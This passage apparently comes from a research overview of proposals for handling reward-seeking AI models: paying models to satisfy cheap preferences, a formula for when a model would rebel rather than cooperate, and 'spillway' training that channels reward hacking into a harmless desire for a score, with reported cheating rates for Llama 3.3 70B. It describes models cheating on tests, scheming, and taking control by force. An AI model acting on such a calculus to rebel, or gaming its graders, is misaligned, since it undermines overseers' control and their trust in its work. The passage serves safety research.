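Developers could leave the detection results out of training, but if their methods still produce signal maximisers, they will detect one after another. They would then have to deploy a model they knew to be misaligned, train against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.

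### Paying for cooperation

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Mallen, 2026) proposes a fourth option, giving the system what it wants. Mallen compares a desire for reward to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger doesn't make people dangerous when they can get food honestly. If a model wants high reward, developers could give it high reward as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If the model wants its behaviour to cause an update to its weights, they could compute an update with a reward of 1 and never deploy the updated copy.

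To find the right payment, developers would take a typical task and give the model a real choice between two options:

- a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work;
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise some neutral outcome, such as the average reward from recent training.

They would adjust the payment until the model had no clear preference, then offer that payment in deployment. If the best cheap outcome has a value of 1 and the neutral one a value of 0, the payment is worth 0.99. Let c be the model's confidence that the developers will pay, and p its chance of successfully taking what it wants by force. It should rebel only if

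p > 0.99 × c

Like Bostrom's secret numbers, the scheme depends heavily on trust. A model that is 95% sure of payment needs about a 94% chance of success before rebelling, while one that is only half sure needs about 50%.

Mallen tried a version of this with Claude Opus 4.6. He offered the model a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good explanation of the Stamp Act of 1765, and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it most wanted. In one attempt it reluctantly chose the donation, but Mallen had accidentally made that option at least as good as the other. In the second attempt it declined to choose. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind, and Mallen is unsure how far to believe it. Both conversations included a draft of the proposal, and they are a poor substitute for choices on real tasks.

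The most serious objection he discusses is that satisfying one motive may leave the model driven mainly by a worse one. If 90% of a model's motivation is a desire for reward and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves power as its main remaining aim. The model would still lose its reward if someone caught it, so it would be more restrained than an ordinary schemer. But developers would need to be fairly confident that nearly all of the model's unintended motives were easy to satisfy, which is harder than finding one that is.

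A satisfied model might also stop trying. The prospect of reward may be all that kept it working after its code had failed the tests ten times. More training could restore its effort, but might also leave it dissatisfied with the reward it is given. Developers could also become complacent and dismiss a dangerous action as one of the model's harmless quirks. Mallen accepts that no reward would reliably restrain a system far more capable than people. He thinks the proposal suits earlier models that mostly want to help but whose desire for a good score spoils work that people can't easily check.

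### Training a preference that developers can satisfy

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes deliberately giving a model a harmless desire for a high score before reinforcement learning begins. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. If a flawed grader later rewards cheating, the hope is that training will strengthen this desire rather than a more dangerous one. In deployment, developers would tell the model that its score is already guaranteed, so that its other motives guide its behaviour.

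The desire would need most of the properties discussed above. The model should care only about the current episode, believe what developers tell it about scoring, ignore offers from anyone else, and keep the same motives after reflection. The score it cares about would not be a number stored in a particular file, so it would have no reason to edit such a file. The proposal compares the model to a student who wants to do well by the teacher's standards and still takes pride in good work after the teacher records the wrong grade.

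A commenter suggested that a model could instead seek reward to protect its good values during training. Woodruff, the proposal's main author, replied that this might teach it to protect bad values in the same way. Apollo Research takes a similar view in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), where the first open question is whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. Apollo thinks the strongest reason to expect this concerns models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later.

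*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports a first attempt, again with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used synthetic documents to describe an AI called PRISM-4 that wants a score of 1 and loses interest once it gets one. They then trained the model on 200 examples in which PRISM-4, with its desire unsatisfied, reasoned about its score and cheated. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that only cheating earned reward. The prompt throughout this stage said that the model's desire was unsatisfied.

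When the prompt then told the model that its score was guaranteed, it cheated on about 10% of attempts at held-out problems. Without the 200 examples, it cheated almost every time, so the documents alone didn't give it a desire that a guaranteed score could satisfy. For comparison, the researchers used inoculation prompting on other models, permitting them to cheat only during training. These models still cheated about 50% of the time with the best general prompt, but almost never with one that described the exact trick. They had no preparation before reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours the spillway method.

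*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports that the model did not correctly acquire the intended motive, although the 10% figure looks encouraging. When its desire was unsatisfied, the model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned the same score. Commenters on the paper suggested a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to cheat after one kind of prompt and the habit did not carry over to another. One proposed changing only the few words in the training prompt that say whether the score is guaranteed. If the model still stopped cheating, it would at least be responding to those words and not to the general look of the prompt.
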